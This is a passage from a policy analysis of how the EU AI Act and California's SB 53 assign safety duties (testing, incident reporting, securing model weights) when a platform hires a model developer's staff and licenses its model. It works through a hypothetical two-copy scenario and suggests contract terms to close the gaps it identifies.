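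- notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will;
- evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, and reduce the risks it finds;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and misuse.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Amendments to the Act postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest, but did not delay these powers.

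The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August. In some of the requests, the Office asked how companies secure their models, have outsiders evaluate them and monitor them after release. The Commission has not named the recipients. A remaining company with a handful of staff might struggle to answer such questions about a model that other people built.

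Many of the remaining companies do not face that problem yet, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. Some models whose developers left in the early deals could therefore get two extra years. Inflection 2.5, released in March 2024, and the models that Character.AI licensed to Google that August would qualify if they were available in the EU before the cutoff.

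### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that adapts someone else's model usually does not become its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes one only if the change is significant, meaning that the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The company then has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one presumably does too, so the company must also notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains.

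For modifications below the one-third threshold, neither the Act nor the guidelines state who is responsible for the modified version. Orrick, a law firm, infers that the original provider remains responsible unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. The Act does not require the modifier to tell the original provider what it changed. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

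The threshold also affects remaining companies that stop building models. Character.AI probably stopped being a provider for most of what it ran when it switched to other companies' models. A rule that took effect in August 2026 still requires it to tell EU users that they are talking to a machine. A remaining company can therefore shed most of the Act's duties on models by giving up its own models, even if its users face the same risks as before.

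Poolside, by contrast, remains the provider of its open model, Laguna, if it offers the model in the EU under its own name. A free, open licence would excuse it from some paperwork, but not from the extra duties that apply if Laguna is classed as a systemic-risk model. Poolside would then have to evaluate the model, although Nvidia has offered jobs to most of the people who built it.

### California's SB 53

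California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a model can be subject to the EU's strictest rules but not to California's law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have additional duties, as Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* explains.

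According to an analysis for the California Legislature, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any catastrophic risks from using its models internally. A large developer's transparency reports must also summarise its risk assessments and describe any part outsiders played in them, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

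Under California's SB 53, frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Theft of a model's weights can be a critical incident, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the law counts it only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone might go unreported.

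The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) applies its revenue test to a developer and its affiliates combined. It defines an affiliate as a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A remaining company that the platform controls would therefore count as large even if it earned almost nothing, while an independent one may not have to publish a safety framework. By insisting that they are separate, the platform and the remaining company may also reduce the remaining company's safety duties.

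The state law's future is less certain than the EU law's, because a federal executive order of December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Two copies of one model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it in the EU and California in early 2026. The developer then gives a platform a license to the model and a copy of the weights, and most of the developer's staff move to the platform. The developer keeps its own copy of the weights and still has 20 employees and $30 million in annual revenue. The platform does not control the developer, and both companies sell access to the model.

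The platform then retrains its copy. Under the EU's guidelines, it becomes the provider of the new version if retraining uses more than a third of the original computing, which here is 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Using 6 × 10²⁵ would make it the provider. If it uses 3 × 10²⁵, who counts as the provider probably depends on whose name is on the product. Two rounds of 3 × 10²⁵ would together pass the threshold, but Orrick points out that the guidelines do not settle whether to add up successive changes.

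The table shows who would have each duty in the EU. It is based on the Commission's guidelines and Orrick's reading of them, which no court has tested.

| Duty | Remaining company's copy | Platform's copy, lightly retrained and sold under the original name | Platform's copy, heavily retrained or sold under the platform's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Remaining company | Probably the remaining company, though it may not know what changed | Platform |
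| Reporting serious incidents | Remaining company | Probably the remaining company, though the platform may learn of them first | Platform |
| Securing the weights | Remaining company | Probably the remaining company, though only the platform can protect its own servers | Platform |

The middle column describes the dangerous case. The law probably places the duties on a company that did not make the changes, cannot see how customers use the modified version and has no access to the servers. The platform made the changes, can see how customers use the model, has access to the servers and employs the people who understand the model.

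Under California law, the remaining company is a frontier developer because it trained the model, but it is too small to need a safety framework. The platform is probably a large frontier developer because of its other models. It is less clear whether it must report incidents involving a model it licensed but did not originally train.

If it does not have to, a report could come very late. Suppose the platform discovers an ordinary critical incident and tells the remaining company 40 days later. The remaining company's 15 days to report would start only then, so it could report 55 days after the discovery and still meet the deadline.

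Security is a shared problem even when the legal duties are clear, because a thief needs only one of the two copies. If the yearly chance of theft is 1% at the platform and 5% at the remaining company, and the two risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is:

*1 − (0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 6%*

Most of that risk comes from the smaller company, and better security at the platform cannot reduce it below 5%.

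### Does the move make models safer?

Platforms have the advantage of more money and computing power for testing, and they have published more about how they manage risk. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that includes Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, met 74% of the indicators on average, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon also signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act. Meta did not sign.

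These figures partly reflect size, since a large company has more people to write policies. They measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Still, outsiders can hold a company to a published framework, and Inflection has not produced the one it promised.

A platform can also be more cautious than the developer whose staff it hires. Google was, if Megan Garcia's account of Character.AI's origins is right. In such a case, rehiring the founders would put them under stricter release rules than they had set for themselves.

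Once a platform hires the developer's team, the developer's board no longer has a say over what the team releases. Some developers, such as OpenAI, have a public mission in their founding documents that their directors must take into account, but it does not bind a platform that hires their researchers. Inflection's policy gave its safety team the power to delay a launch. Wang and colleagues found no published evidence that Microsoft gave its own safety team comparable authority, though it may have done so privately.

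Siegel Singh argues that deals that escape review reduce safety by leaving less variety in the technologies on the market. This is plausible because one company's blind spot matters less when others build models differently. But her essay offers no evidence from the deals, and no public data compare the safety of models made by the same team before and after a move.

The move could make the hired team's new models safer or less safe, depending on how good the developer's own checks were. The older model is more worrying, because the remaining company still runs it but has few people left who know why it behaves as it does. Good technical documentation helps, and the EU requires providers to keep it up to date, but someone still has to run new tests when users find new ways to misuse the model. The platform's extra resources don't go to that model unless the contract provides for it.

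### Contract terms that would close the gap

The simplest remedy is to list every released model and each copy of it, and to name the company that must test each one, set its safeguards and withdraw it if necessary. Orrick recommends related terms for any company that lets others modify its model. Under these terms, the licensee would report changes promptly, supply the documents the law requires, accept audits and cover fines for its own breaches. The licensor could also restrict the licensee's changes. In the two-copies example, these terms would give the remaining company the information it needs to meet its duties.

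The remaining company may be about to pay most of the licence fee it received to shareholders. Before it does, the parties could set aside part of the fee to pay for monitoring. If three engineers cost $1 million each a year, employing them to monitor an old model for three years would cost $9 million, or about 1.5% of the $620 million that Microsoft paid for Inflection's licence.

The developer and the platform should notify each other of incidents quickly, perhaps within 24 hours to match California's shortest deadline. Each should also have a right to the other's fixes, so a licence limited to what existed at signing, like Microsoft's, would need an exception for later safety corrections. The platform would also have to share corrections that the hired team makes to the platform's copy of the model, if they work on the developer's original.

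Keeping safety staff is harder because they are free to leave. The remaining company could offer them bonuses to stay until it retires the model. Otherwise, the platform could promise a set number of hours of help from people who know the model. That help should last as long as the model is in use, unlike Microsoft's temporary support for Inflection.

Competition law gives the parties reasons to resist some of this. If a platform could veto the remaining company's releases, it would have more control over that company, and a competition authority might then conclude that the deal was a merger. Rivals that share plans for future models can also breach competition law. Duties to warn, document and correct carry less legal risk than a right to approve releases, because each company still makes its own decisions.

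A contract must also cover what happens if the remaining company closes, as Ascend.io is doing. Before closing, the company could hand its duties to the platform or withdraw the model. If the model's weights are already public, as Laguna's are, a contract can only name who will keep publishing warnings and corrected versions.
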